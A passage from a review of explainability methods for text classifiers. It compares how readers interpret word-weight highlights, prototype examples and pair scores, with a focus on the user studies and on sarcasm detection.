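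These distortions are real but seem small. The test statistic was 729 for colour, 4.4 for colour rank, 4.2 for word length and about 2 or less for the rest. Such statistics show how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not its size. The published curves use the statistical model's internal scale, so they don't show how many points a long word gains on the 1-to-7 scale.

Strongly positive or negative words also received higher ratings than their colour explained. Workers apparently based their ratings partly on their own view of which words matter. One worker gave a 3 to a red full stop after "Room was amazing", "even though the AI coded it as red color".

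This worker saw the colour correctly but didn't believe it. That was reasonable because the weights were random, but with a real classifier the same disbelief could lead a reader to dismiss a revealing highlight such as LIME's "Posting".

Schuff and colleagues ran two more experiments, one with German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, the other with English reviews and real weights from integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences, first with random weights and then with SHAP values from a real model. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

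| Experiment | People | Word length | Word position | Sentence length | Time in session | Colour rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuff and colleagues, English, random | 50 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Schuff and colleagues, German, random | 25 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Schuff and colleagues, English, integrated gradients | 60 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia, random | 64 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
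| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia, SHAP | 36 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Word length was the only factor that mattered in all five experiments. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German experiment, so it is probably not a general problem.

### Two attempts at a correction

In the experiment with integrated gradients, Schuff and colleagues also tested bar charts and corrected colours, showing each person 50 sentences with each of these and 50 with ordinary colours.

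The bar chart gives each word a bar in an area separate from the text. Every word gets the same width in this area, which has a fixed top and bottom. With this display, word length no longer affected the ratings.

To correct the colours, a program uses the first experiment's results to predict which words people will overrate or underrate, then repeatedly fades the overrated words and deepens the underrated ones. With the corrected colours, ratings no longer changed over the session. This is weak evidence that the correction helped, because the ordinary colours produced no significant change in this experiment either. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different pattern.

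Neither display removed most of the other distortions. People still judged words relative to each other when they saw the bar chart, which Schuff and colleagues had expected to prevent this.

Bar charts still look like the better remedy. Correcting the colours gives two words with the same weight different shades if one is longer, which would mislead a reader who compares the shades carefully. The correction also depends on data from earlier readers, who may differ from later ones.

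### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the colour of one word changes how people read the word next to it. A word-weighting method may give "New" and "York" separate weights, but people read them as one name. The researchers counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often, as "ice hockey" does.

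With random weights, the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. Inside a phrase, a word of medium colour seemed more important when the word to its left was darker, so a dark "New" would raise the rating of "York". When the words were unrelated, a word seemed less important beside a darker neighbour.

In the second experiment, which used SHAP values, only the right-hand neighbour inside a phrase had a significant effect, whereas in the random experiment every neighbour except that one did. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SHAP values within a sentence depend on each other. The second experiment also had far fewer raters, so it could more easily have missed an effect. The experiments show that neighbours can influence how people read a highlight, but they don't allow a designer to predict the direction of the effect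 for a given word. The influence was also slight. In the random experiment, no neighbour effect had a test statistic above 1.5, compared with 581 for colour.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing weights word by word, but they did not test an alternative. Highlighting whole phrases would avoid the problem with "New York" but would probably be less exact, since phrase pairs never had the best comprehensiveness score in Sun and colleagues' tests.

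These five experiments show that people's impression of a weight differs from the weight shown. People didn't have to predict a classifier's output in any of them, so we don't know whether a difference of this size would change anyone's prediction.

### Choosing the prototype that fits

Hong and colleagues tested how people read prototypes by asking participants whether they would make the same match as the network. The study compared ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence to a prototype, with ProSeNet, which matches whole reviews to prototypes. Of the 111 participants, 42 were non-technical crowdworkers. The others held at least a master's degree and knew recurrent neural networks well.

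The survey had ten questions for each network, based on Yelp reviews. People saw a text and chose the most fitting prototype from four options: the network's actual match, two other prototypes picked at random, and "None of the above".

Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet significantly more often than with ProSeNet. Hong and colleagues give the agreement rates only in a chart, but a second survey of ProtoryNet gives a rough idea of the level. In that survey, 37 people tried to pick the correct sequence of prototypes for a whole review from four options. They were right about 60% of the time, which was lower than the accuracy for single prototypes but well above the 25% expected from guessing.

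People also found ProtoryNet's prototypes easier to choose between. The technical and non-technical groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the network, and Hong and colleagues conclude that non-technical people understand prototypes equally well. But one group had only 42 people, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

Agreement shows that the network's pairing looks sensible to people, but not that they know which shared feature produced the match or how the match affected the label. For the "pricey but well worth it" sentence, a reader choosing among "I love this place", "Food was terrible" and ProtoryNet's match might well pick the match, because it is the only one about money. That would count as agreement even if the reader took the sentence as praise and didn't know that ProtoryNet scores the matched complaint as strongly negative.

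Random wrong options also make the question easy. If both have the opposite sentiment to the review, people can answer from sentiment alone. Harder options would test people's understanding better. For example, if one prototype shared only the sentence's topic and another shared only its mood, people would have to decide which kind of similarity the network uses.

The survey's result supports ProtoryNet's prototypes over ProSeNet's. It doesn't show whether either is easier to read than highlights, because the survey did not include word weights.

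### Finding the match that caused an error

The diagnosis questions in the same survey come closer to testing understanding. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one network and taught them how it classifies reviews. They then showed people three reviews that the network had misclassified and asked them to point out the badly matched prototype.

Both groups were more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference was significant only for the technical group. Hong and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to ProtoryNet's shorter prototypes. This is plausible, since a reader can compare two sentences faster than two reviews. But the survey didn't vary length alone. ProtoryNet also matches each sentence separately, which helps the reader see where to look for the fault.

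The lessons differed too. People assigned to ProtoryNet saw a four-sentence review with a prototype for each sentence and a chart of the sentiment falling from 0.9. People assigned to ProSeNet had to follow a calculation that multiplied each of three similarities by a confidence score and added the results to get 3.6052. ProSeNet may have done worse partly because its calculation was harder to learn.

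The correct answers are also open to doubt, because Hong and colleagues chose them by discussing the examples among themselves. They report that most participants later agreed with their choices. But both groups may have picked the match that looked worst to a human reader, and a different match could have caused the error. ProtoryNet passes its matches through a recurrent network, so the effect of one match depends on the others. Replacing the suspected prototype with a better one and running the network again would show whether the label changes.

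### Which explanation people prefer

Several claims for prototypes concern how intuitive they are, and the simplest way to test these claims is to ask people which explanation they prefer. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 crowdworkers in *How Can I Explain This to You?* Each question showed an input, the model's label and two explanations of different kinds, and people chose the better one. The example-based explanations showed the training items closest to the input in the network's last convolutional layer. After removing careless respondents, the researchers had 4,970 answers.

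The table shows how often people chose the examples when the examples were one of the two options, and the same rate for the most popular other method. Grad-CAM++ colours the parts of the input that most affected the network's output.

| Input | Examples | Most popular alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 89.6% | 50.8% (Grad-CAM++) |
| Heart recordings | 84.8% | 42.0% (Grad-CAM++) |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% (Grad-CAM++) |
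| Text | 43.7% | 70.4% (LIME) |

Examples ranked first by a wide margin for everything except text. For the text, tweets that a network had labelled positive or negative, LIME ranked first, SHAP second at 59.9%, examples third, and Anchor last at 25.8%. The margins of error are about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the order.

The 43.7% figure probably overstates how often people preferred examples to word weights, because it includes comparisons with Anchor. The other methods beat Anchor 74% of the time on average. If examples beat it at the same rate, they won only about 28% of their comparisons with LIME and SHAP.

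Jeyakumar and colleagues say the exception arose because LIME's highlights usually matched people's own sense of which words were positive or negative, and because the nearest training tweets could seem unrelated to the input. In their illustration, the network labels the tweet "Cooking with my stepfather" as positive, and one of the examples is "joggin'… with my mom!". Both tweets describe doing something with a relative, but they also share the words "with my", so the reader can't tell which similarity the network used.

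Examples may have done poorly partly because this network is fairly simple and was not built on a pretrained language model. A better encoder would probably find closer neighbours. But tweets suit examples well, since three of them take only a few seconds to read. With full restaurant reviews, the extra reading could make examples even less popular.

Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results show which methods appeal to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which methods are superior. The preference for LIME therefore doesn't mean that LIME explained the network better. This kind of vote favours explanations that match what people already believe, and the researchers describe how an accurate heat map can lose votes. If a network recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it, an accurate heat map will cover the sky, but people would rather see the aeroplane marked.

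The question also left open what the explanation was for. Someone who wants to catch errors might choose differently from someone who wants reassurance. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), one reviewer objected that the study didn't address the fact that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem. Preference is weak evidence of understanding, since the ratings by Hase and Bansal's students did not clearly predict success. But anyone who recommends examples for text because people find them more intuitive still has to account for the study's result.

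### Do people misread examples too?

These studies looked much more closely at how people read highlights than at how they read examples. Highlights are easier to study because each colour stands for a number that researchers can compare with people's ratings. Prototypes usually appear without such a number.

Researchers could still run a comparable experiment. Proto-Trex calculates a similarity for every prototype it shows, so researchers could hide the numbers and ask people to estimate them. They could then test whether an example's length, label or place in the list changes the estimates. The "hidden gem" review would be a good test case, since it ranked first despite its lower similarity. Researchers could also ask people to mark the words they think produced a match, then delete those words and measure how far the similarity falls.

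People would probably misread examples too. Some of the workers in Schuff and colleagues' study relied on their own opinion of which words mattered even when they could read the answer from a colour. With an example, readers have to decide for themselves which similarity matters, so there is more room for their own opinions. None of these studies measured how far people misread examples, so the distortions found in how people read highlights are not a good reason to switch to examples.

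## Sarcasm and other figurative language

Figurative language may be a better reason to switch. Its intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, as in sarcasm, metaphor and idiom, so the evidence for a label often isn't in any single word. Wen and Rezapour (2026), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, illustrate this with a sarcastic comment: "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!" The sarcasm comes from the clash between the complaint and the praise. Researchers call this clash incongruity, and a list with one score per word can't record it.

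### A clash that word weights leave out

In the "not bad" example, the weights gave a misleading picture of both words. With sarcasm, the weights can look sensible and still omit the main point. Suppose two classifiers give these probabilities of sarcasm (the numbers are invented):

| Parts present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the complaint about rain | 0.1 | 0.5 |
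| "This is great!" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Classifier A responds only to the clash between a complaint about rain and a word of praise, while classifier B treats them as two separate signs of sarcasm and adds them up. But each part has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both classifiers, so readers would see the same colours and couldn't tell that "This is great!" alone gets 0.1 from classifier A and 0.5 from classifier B.

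A matched example could explain sarcasm better. If the classifier paired the comment with "Another Monday, just what I needed", most readers would recognise the same kind of joke. But the classifier may have matched the two only because both are short remarks about everyday annoyances, in which case readers would wrongly think it can recognise sarcasm.

Wen and Rezapour argue that word weights are least helpful when a sarcastic text contains no strongly emotional words. The weights may then be similar across the whole sentence, and "humans are ill-equipped to interpret them". Schramowski and colleagues made this remark about the weights inside a network. Wen and Rezapour apply it to word weights but cite no study of readers to support it.

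### How the sarcasm network works

Wen and Rezapour believe theirs is the first prototype network for sarcasm. It analyses each comment in two ways. The first uses the whole comment, joined to the post it replies to if there is one. An encoder, either SBERT or RoBERTa-large, turns this text into an embedding, which the network compares with 20 semantic prototypes for sarcastic comments and 20 for other comments.

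The second analysis, of sentiment, divides the comment into an explicit part (the sentiment words) and an implicit part (everything else). In the rainy-day comment, "great" is explicit, and the complaint about the weather is implicit. SiEBERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, embeds each part separately. The network then compares both embeddings with a set of positive and negative sentiment prototypes.

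All the comparisons use the same measure of similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e,p)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is like ProtoryNet's measure, but it squares the distance between the embedding $e$ and the prototype $p$. $\sigma$ determines how fast the similarity falls with distance, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. In the accompanying text, similarity rises with distance, which is the reverse of the formula. As in Proto-Trex, a final layer takes a weighted sum of the similarities, which here gives a probability of sarcasm.

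To teach the network about clashes, Wen and Rezapour add an incongruity loss to the usual terms for training prototypes. It requires a sentiment label for each part of the comment. SiEBERT labels the explicit part as positive or negative. The implicit part gets its label by a rule: the same label as the explicit part if the comment is not sarcastic, and the opposite label if it is. A small extra classifier $h$ tries to predict these labels from the similarities, and the loss penalises its mistakes:

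$$L_{\mathrm{inco}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(z_i^{ep}\log P\bigl(h(w_i^{st,ep})=z_i^{ep}\bigr)+z_i^{ip}\log P\bigl(h(w_i^{st,ip})=z_i^{ip}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $z_i^{ep}$ and $z_i^{ip}$ are the labels of the explicit and implicit parts of comment $i$, and $w_i^{st,ep}$ and $w_i^{st,ip}$ are the lists of their similarities to the sentiment prototypes. In the formula as written, a label of 0 would make its term zero, so it is presumably shorthand for ordinary cross-entropy.

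### Does the network detect the clash?

For the rainy-day comment, the rule gives the right answer, since a complaint about rain is negative. But nobody checks the sentiment of the implicit part. For a sincere comment such as "I love my dog", the rule labels "I my dog" as positive. Given the explicit label, the implicit label only repeats whether the comment is sarcastic. The incongruity loss may therefore help mainly by giving the network the sarcasm label a second time.

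The final layer adds up contributions, as classifier B does. It can raise the score for a positive explicit part and raise it again for a negative implicit part, which would handle most sarcasm of the rainy-day kind. But because it adds one score per part, it can't use those two parts to score both kinds of clash high (praise for something bad and complaints about something good) while scoring sincere praise and sincere complaints low.

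Wen and Rezapour chose this simple layer because more complex ways of combining the parts would make it harder to see how much each prototype contributed. The incongruity loss, which they say captures the interaction between explicit and implicit sentiment, only shapes the network during training, and even then $h$ evaluates each part separately. If the network detects the clash itself, it probably does so inside the encoder that processes the whole comment, where readers can't follow it.

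Comments without sentiment words cause a further problem. For these, the network uses a fixed phrase with neutral-to-positive sentiment as the explicit part, so one side of the supposed clash isn't in the comment. Yet Wen and Rezapour's case for prototypes relies mainly on comments of this kind.

### Accuracy with and without the incongruity loss

Wen and Rezapour compare their network with GRU-Attention, a recurrent network whose attention weights explain its decisions word by word. The table gives F1 scores on tweets, online dialogues and the SARC collection of Reddit comments. The prototype networks in the table use RoBERTa-large.

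| Network | Twitter | Dialogues | SARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU-Attention | 98.7 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Semantic prototypes only | 97.3 | 82.7 | 81.0 |
| With sentiment prototypes | 97.5 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| With sentiment prototypes and incongruity loss | 98.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 |

The full network is clearly better on dialogues and slightly better on SARC. On Twitter it is worse by 0.3 points, which is only about two of the 588 test tweets. For SARC, Wen and Rezapour also gave the network personality features, to compare it with an earlier model that uses them. The prototypes they display don't show how those features affected a decision.

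These scores suggest that a sarcasm classifier can offer examples and still be at least as accurate as one that offers attention weights. They don't show whether the prototypes reduce accuracy, because RoBERTa-large is a much stronger encoder than a GRU. A fair comparison would use RoBERTa-large without prototypes. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Wen and Rezapour computed word weights for that model, but neither version of the paper reports the model's F1 score.

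Most of the network's performance comes from the semantic prototypes. Adding sentiment prototypes changed F1 by 0.2 points at most, and the incongruity loss then raised it by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9 points. (Wen and Rezapour give the last gain as 2.9%, which doesn't match their scores of 81.1 and 83.0.) The gains fit the idea that a clash of sentiment marks sarcasm, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that using the sarcasm label twice in training helps the network. Training $h$ to predict sarcasm directly would help distinguish the two explanations.

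### What the displayed examples reveal

Wen and Rezapour conclude that prototypes give "more intuitive and human-readable explanations for sarcasm" than a distribution of word scores. They base this on a table of example comments, each with its nearest prototypes and their distances. No participants read or rated the explanations. One of their research questions is how well the explanations represent the network's true reasoning, but they answer it with the same examples and don't test what happens when a prototype is removed.

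One strength of the semantic prototypes is that their captions match them exactly, because Wen and Rezapour project each prototype onto a real training comment (for SARC, the nearest in a random tenth of the comments).

It is less clear what readers learn from these comments, because what they share with the input is mostly its topic. In one case, the SBERT prototypes are comments expressing doubt that government rules on cigarettes and drugs work, and Wen and Rezapour point to their significant overlap with the input. But someone could sincerely doubt those rules in much the same words. If the network had learned only that Reddit users are often sarcastic about regulation, it could easily display the same prototypes. Showing the nearest non-sarcastic comment on the same topic beside the prototypes would help readers see the difference.

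The yellow highlights in the table make the matches look more convincing than they are. Wen and Rezapour added them by hand, and they say in the 2026 version that the highlights are only there to guide the reader. The highlights mark what Wen and Rezapour thought the comments had in common, so they aren't evidence of what the network compared.

The sentiment prototypes would be more relevant, because they are the part of the network designed to represent the clash. Wen and Rezapour list the lack of examples from this part as a limitation. A display could match "great" to a cheerful comment and the rest of the rainy-day comment to a gloomy one, which would show both sides of the clash more directly than a single sarcastic comment about the weather. It might also look odd, because the sentiment prototypes start from whole comments, but the network compares them with fragments.

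The evidence against word weights is just as thin. The 2025 preprint included a figure with SHAP values for two sarcastic comments. In the first, SHAP gave "well" a large weight, which Wen and Rezapour counted as a success. The second had no strongly emotional word, and SHAP spread positive weights over many words, which they found less intuitive. The 2026 version keeps the conclusion but drops the figure. The spread-out weights may well be accurate if the model relied on many words, and one comment can't show how well readers would understand such weights.

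### Which words people and models pick out

Highlights sometimes work quite well for sarcasm. Jang, Yu and Frassinelli (2023), in *Figurative Language Processing*, trained classifiers to sort 4,342 sentences into sarcasm, simile, idiom and metaphor. They used SHAP to find the 20 most important words for each type. They also asked 15 native English speakers to sort 56 of the sentences and name one to three words that decided each answer.

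For sarcasm, the people and most of the models relied on positive words. BERT's top five were "refreshing", "thankful", "proud", "praised" and "thrilled". This makes sense for sentences such as "Grad school was so comforting that I had no choice but to drop out". For metaphors, people and the language models tended to choose verbs, such as "fertilize" in a sentence about a tax cut fertilizing the economy.

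However, the data contained no literal sentences. A classifier could therefore separate sarcasm from metaphor by looking for positive words, without detecting any clash. Highlighting "comforting" might then be a complete explanation of its decision. Wen and Rezapour's network has the harder task of separating sarcasm from sincere praise, for which positive words aren't enough. Jang and colleagues also counted each word separately, so even if people named both halves of a clash, you couldn't tell from the totals which words they had paired.

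RoBERTa was as accurate as BERT, with an F1 of 0.95, but it relied on very different words. Its top words for sarcasm were "increase", "donated", "videos", "saving" and "boost". Readers would probably find these highlights baffling, though such highlights can expose a real fault, as "Posting" did. Wen and Rezapour's most accurate version uses a larger RoBERTa model. If its similarities also depend on words that few people would think of, the prototypes won't show which words they are.

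Punctuation raises the same concern. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022) describes a study that used SHAP and LIME to show that punctuation and strong words are important for detecting irony.

Idioms are a better argument against word weights, because neither the words that mattered to the models nor those that mattered to people showed a clear pattern. The meaning of "rule of thumb" comes from the whole phrase. A training sentence with the same idiom would be a helpful example, but one with a different idiom might not help.

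Examples also help only if readers recognise what the texts have in common. Jang and colleagues' participants rarely confused sarcasm with anything else, but they correctly identified only 5 of 14 metaphors and mistook the rest for idioms. Readers who can't recognise a metaphor are unlikely to see why a classifier matched two of them. If examples help with figurative language, they will probably help more with sarcasm than with metaphor.

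### Harmful memes

A meme usually combines a picture with a short caption, and its point may depend on both. *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes* (Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of explaining classifiers of hateful or misogynous memes. The first trains a neural classifier and then searches its training data for similar memes. The second, xDNN, classifies a meme by its most similar prototype. Both methods show examples, so the study doesn't compare examples with word weights. Thakur and colleagues also judged the explanations on their own, without participants.

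Thakur and colleagues' main illustration is a misogynous meme of a woman in a kitchen. A classifier given only the caption labelled it correctly and with high confidence, but the training memes it retrieved were about feminism in general, and none was about women in the kitchen. A classifier given only the picture also retrieved memes on the right topic, but their intended meaning was somewhat different. Combining the caption and the picture gave the best matches. They take the caption-only result as a sign that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. It also shows that examples of figurative content can easily match in topic but differ in meaning, as the sarcasm prototypes may do.

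The xDNN prototypes were less useful. The method should select typical cases, but it turned every training meme into a prototype (10,000 for the misogyny task), so in effect it searched for the single nearest neighbour. When it used only captions, the nearest prototype to the kitchen meme was an unrelated image that wasn't misogynous. Under xDNN's rule, the kitchen meme would take that prototype's label, so a reader who noticed the poor match could have suspected an error.

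When xDNN used pictures, the nearest prototype was a misogynous meme with a cartoon character. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the picture encoder connected the two memes through the abstract idea of objectification. This is possible, but half the training memes for this task were misogynous, so a random match would have had the right label half the time.

The search for similar memes was also more accurate than xDNN. Using both caption and picture, it detected misogyny with an F1 score of 0.701, compared with 0.648 for xDNN.

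### The missing comparison with readers

No published experiment appears to test whether examples or word weights help people understand a classifier of sarcasm, metaphor, idiom or implicit hate. Among the nearest studies, *HatePrototypes* (2025) builds prototypes for explicit and implicit hate speech from as few as 50 examples per class, but reports only how well they classify posts, not how well people understand them. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* includes simulatability tests. Its ten participants evaluated three explanation techniques, and integrated gradients proved more consistent and plausible. But ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and misogyny is often literal, so the results may not apply to figurative language.

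The rainy-day comment would make a good test item. An experimenter could show people the network's label for it, explained by either word weights or prototypes, then ask them to predict its label for "Oh yes, a sunny day at last! This is great!" The new comment keeps the topic, the style and the word "great" but removes the clash. People who think the network matches topics will predict sarcasm, while those who think it detects clashes will not. Comparing their predictions with the network's actual label would show which group is right.

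### Scores for pairs of words

Like examples, pair scores are an alternative to word weights. They would capture the reversal in "not bad", and they can also capture a clash. For the two invented classifiers, the pair score is 0.8 for A (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1) and zero for B (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1). The scores distinguish the classifier that responds to the clash, which neither word weights nor a matched example could do reliably.

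Finding the right pairs is difficult. Sun and colleagues compared phrase pairs with the words and pairs that annotators had marked for an inference task. Agreement was 78.26% for individual words but only 57.40% for whole pairs. So the highlighted phrases often contained the words that people considered important, but did not always connect them as people would. For sarcasm, a reader mainly needs to see that connection. But Sun and colleagues did not test sarcasm, and disagreement with annotators doesn't prove that the pairs are unfaithful.

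Pair scores also require both sides of the clash to be in the text. If someone says "Lovely weather" during a storm, the sentence contains nothing to pair with "lovely". *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019) distinguishes explicit from implicit incongruity. Its crowdworkers mostly interpreted irony by replacing a word with its opposite or adding a negation, but their choice of strategy depended partly on which kind of incongruity they saw.

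The context needed to recognize sarcasm may be earlier in the conversation. For *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018), crowdworkers read a sarcastic reply and marked the sentences in the previous message that they thought had triggered it. If a classifier reads both messages, an explanation could score pairs of words, with one word from each message. Prototypes would need the same context, because a reader who doesn't know there was a storm may not see why "Lovely weather" is sarcastic.

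### Written explanations

A sentence can state what clashes with what, even when part of the clash is outside the text. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) describes how researchers have taken a similar approach to implicit hate. They replaced highlighted words with written statements of what a post implies, because the evidence isn't always in the post's exact words.

Recent studies of sarcasm explanations mostly measure how well the explanations interpret the text. *Nek Minit* (2025) uses 150 sarcastic texts each from Australian and Indian English, with reference explanations by two of its authors, one native to each country. For *MuVaC* (2026), five volunteers rated explanations of sarcastic dialogues from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. MuVaC came second to Qwen2.5VL-7b, a general-purpose model. These tests suit systems meant to explain jokes, but a correct explanation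 of a joke may have nothing to do with why a classifier labelled it sarcastic.

Written explanations can also sound convincing when they are wrong. *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation* (2025) gives the example of a sarcastic post whose writer meant that the safety netting at a baseball game does not spoil the view. GPT-4o mini's explanation reads well but reverses this meaning, describing the post as an exaggerated complaint by someone who cared more about the view than about safety. In another example, GPT-4o mini correctly explained a post that the paper's own model got wrong. The paper also includes a human evaluation on 20 samples.

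Fluent prose may add little to an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a fixed template that identified the most important sentence helped considerably more than a fluent rewriting of the top-ranked evidence. The test did not include human readers or sarcasm, but a template might suit sarcasm too. It could show "rainy day" and "great" as the clashing parts, along with their pair score, so readers could see what the classifier combined and check it by changing either part.
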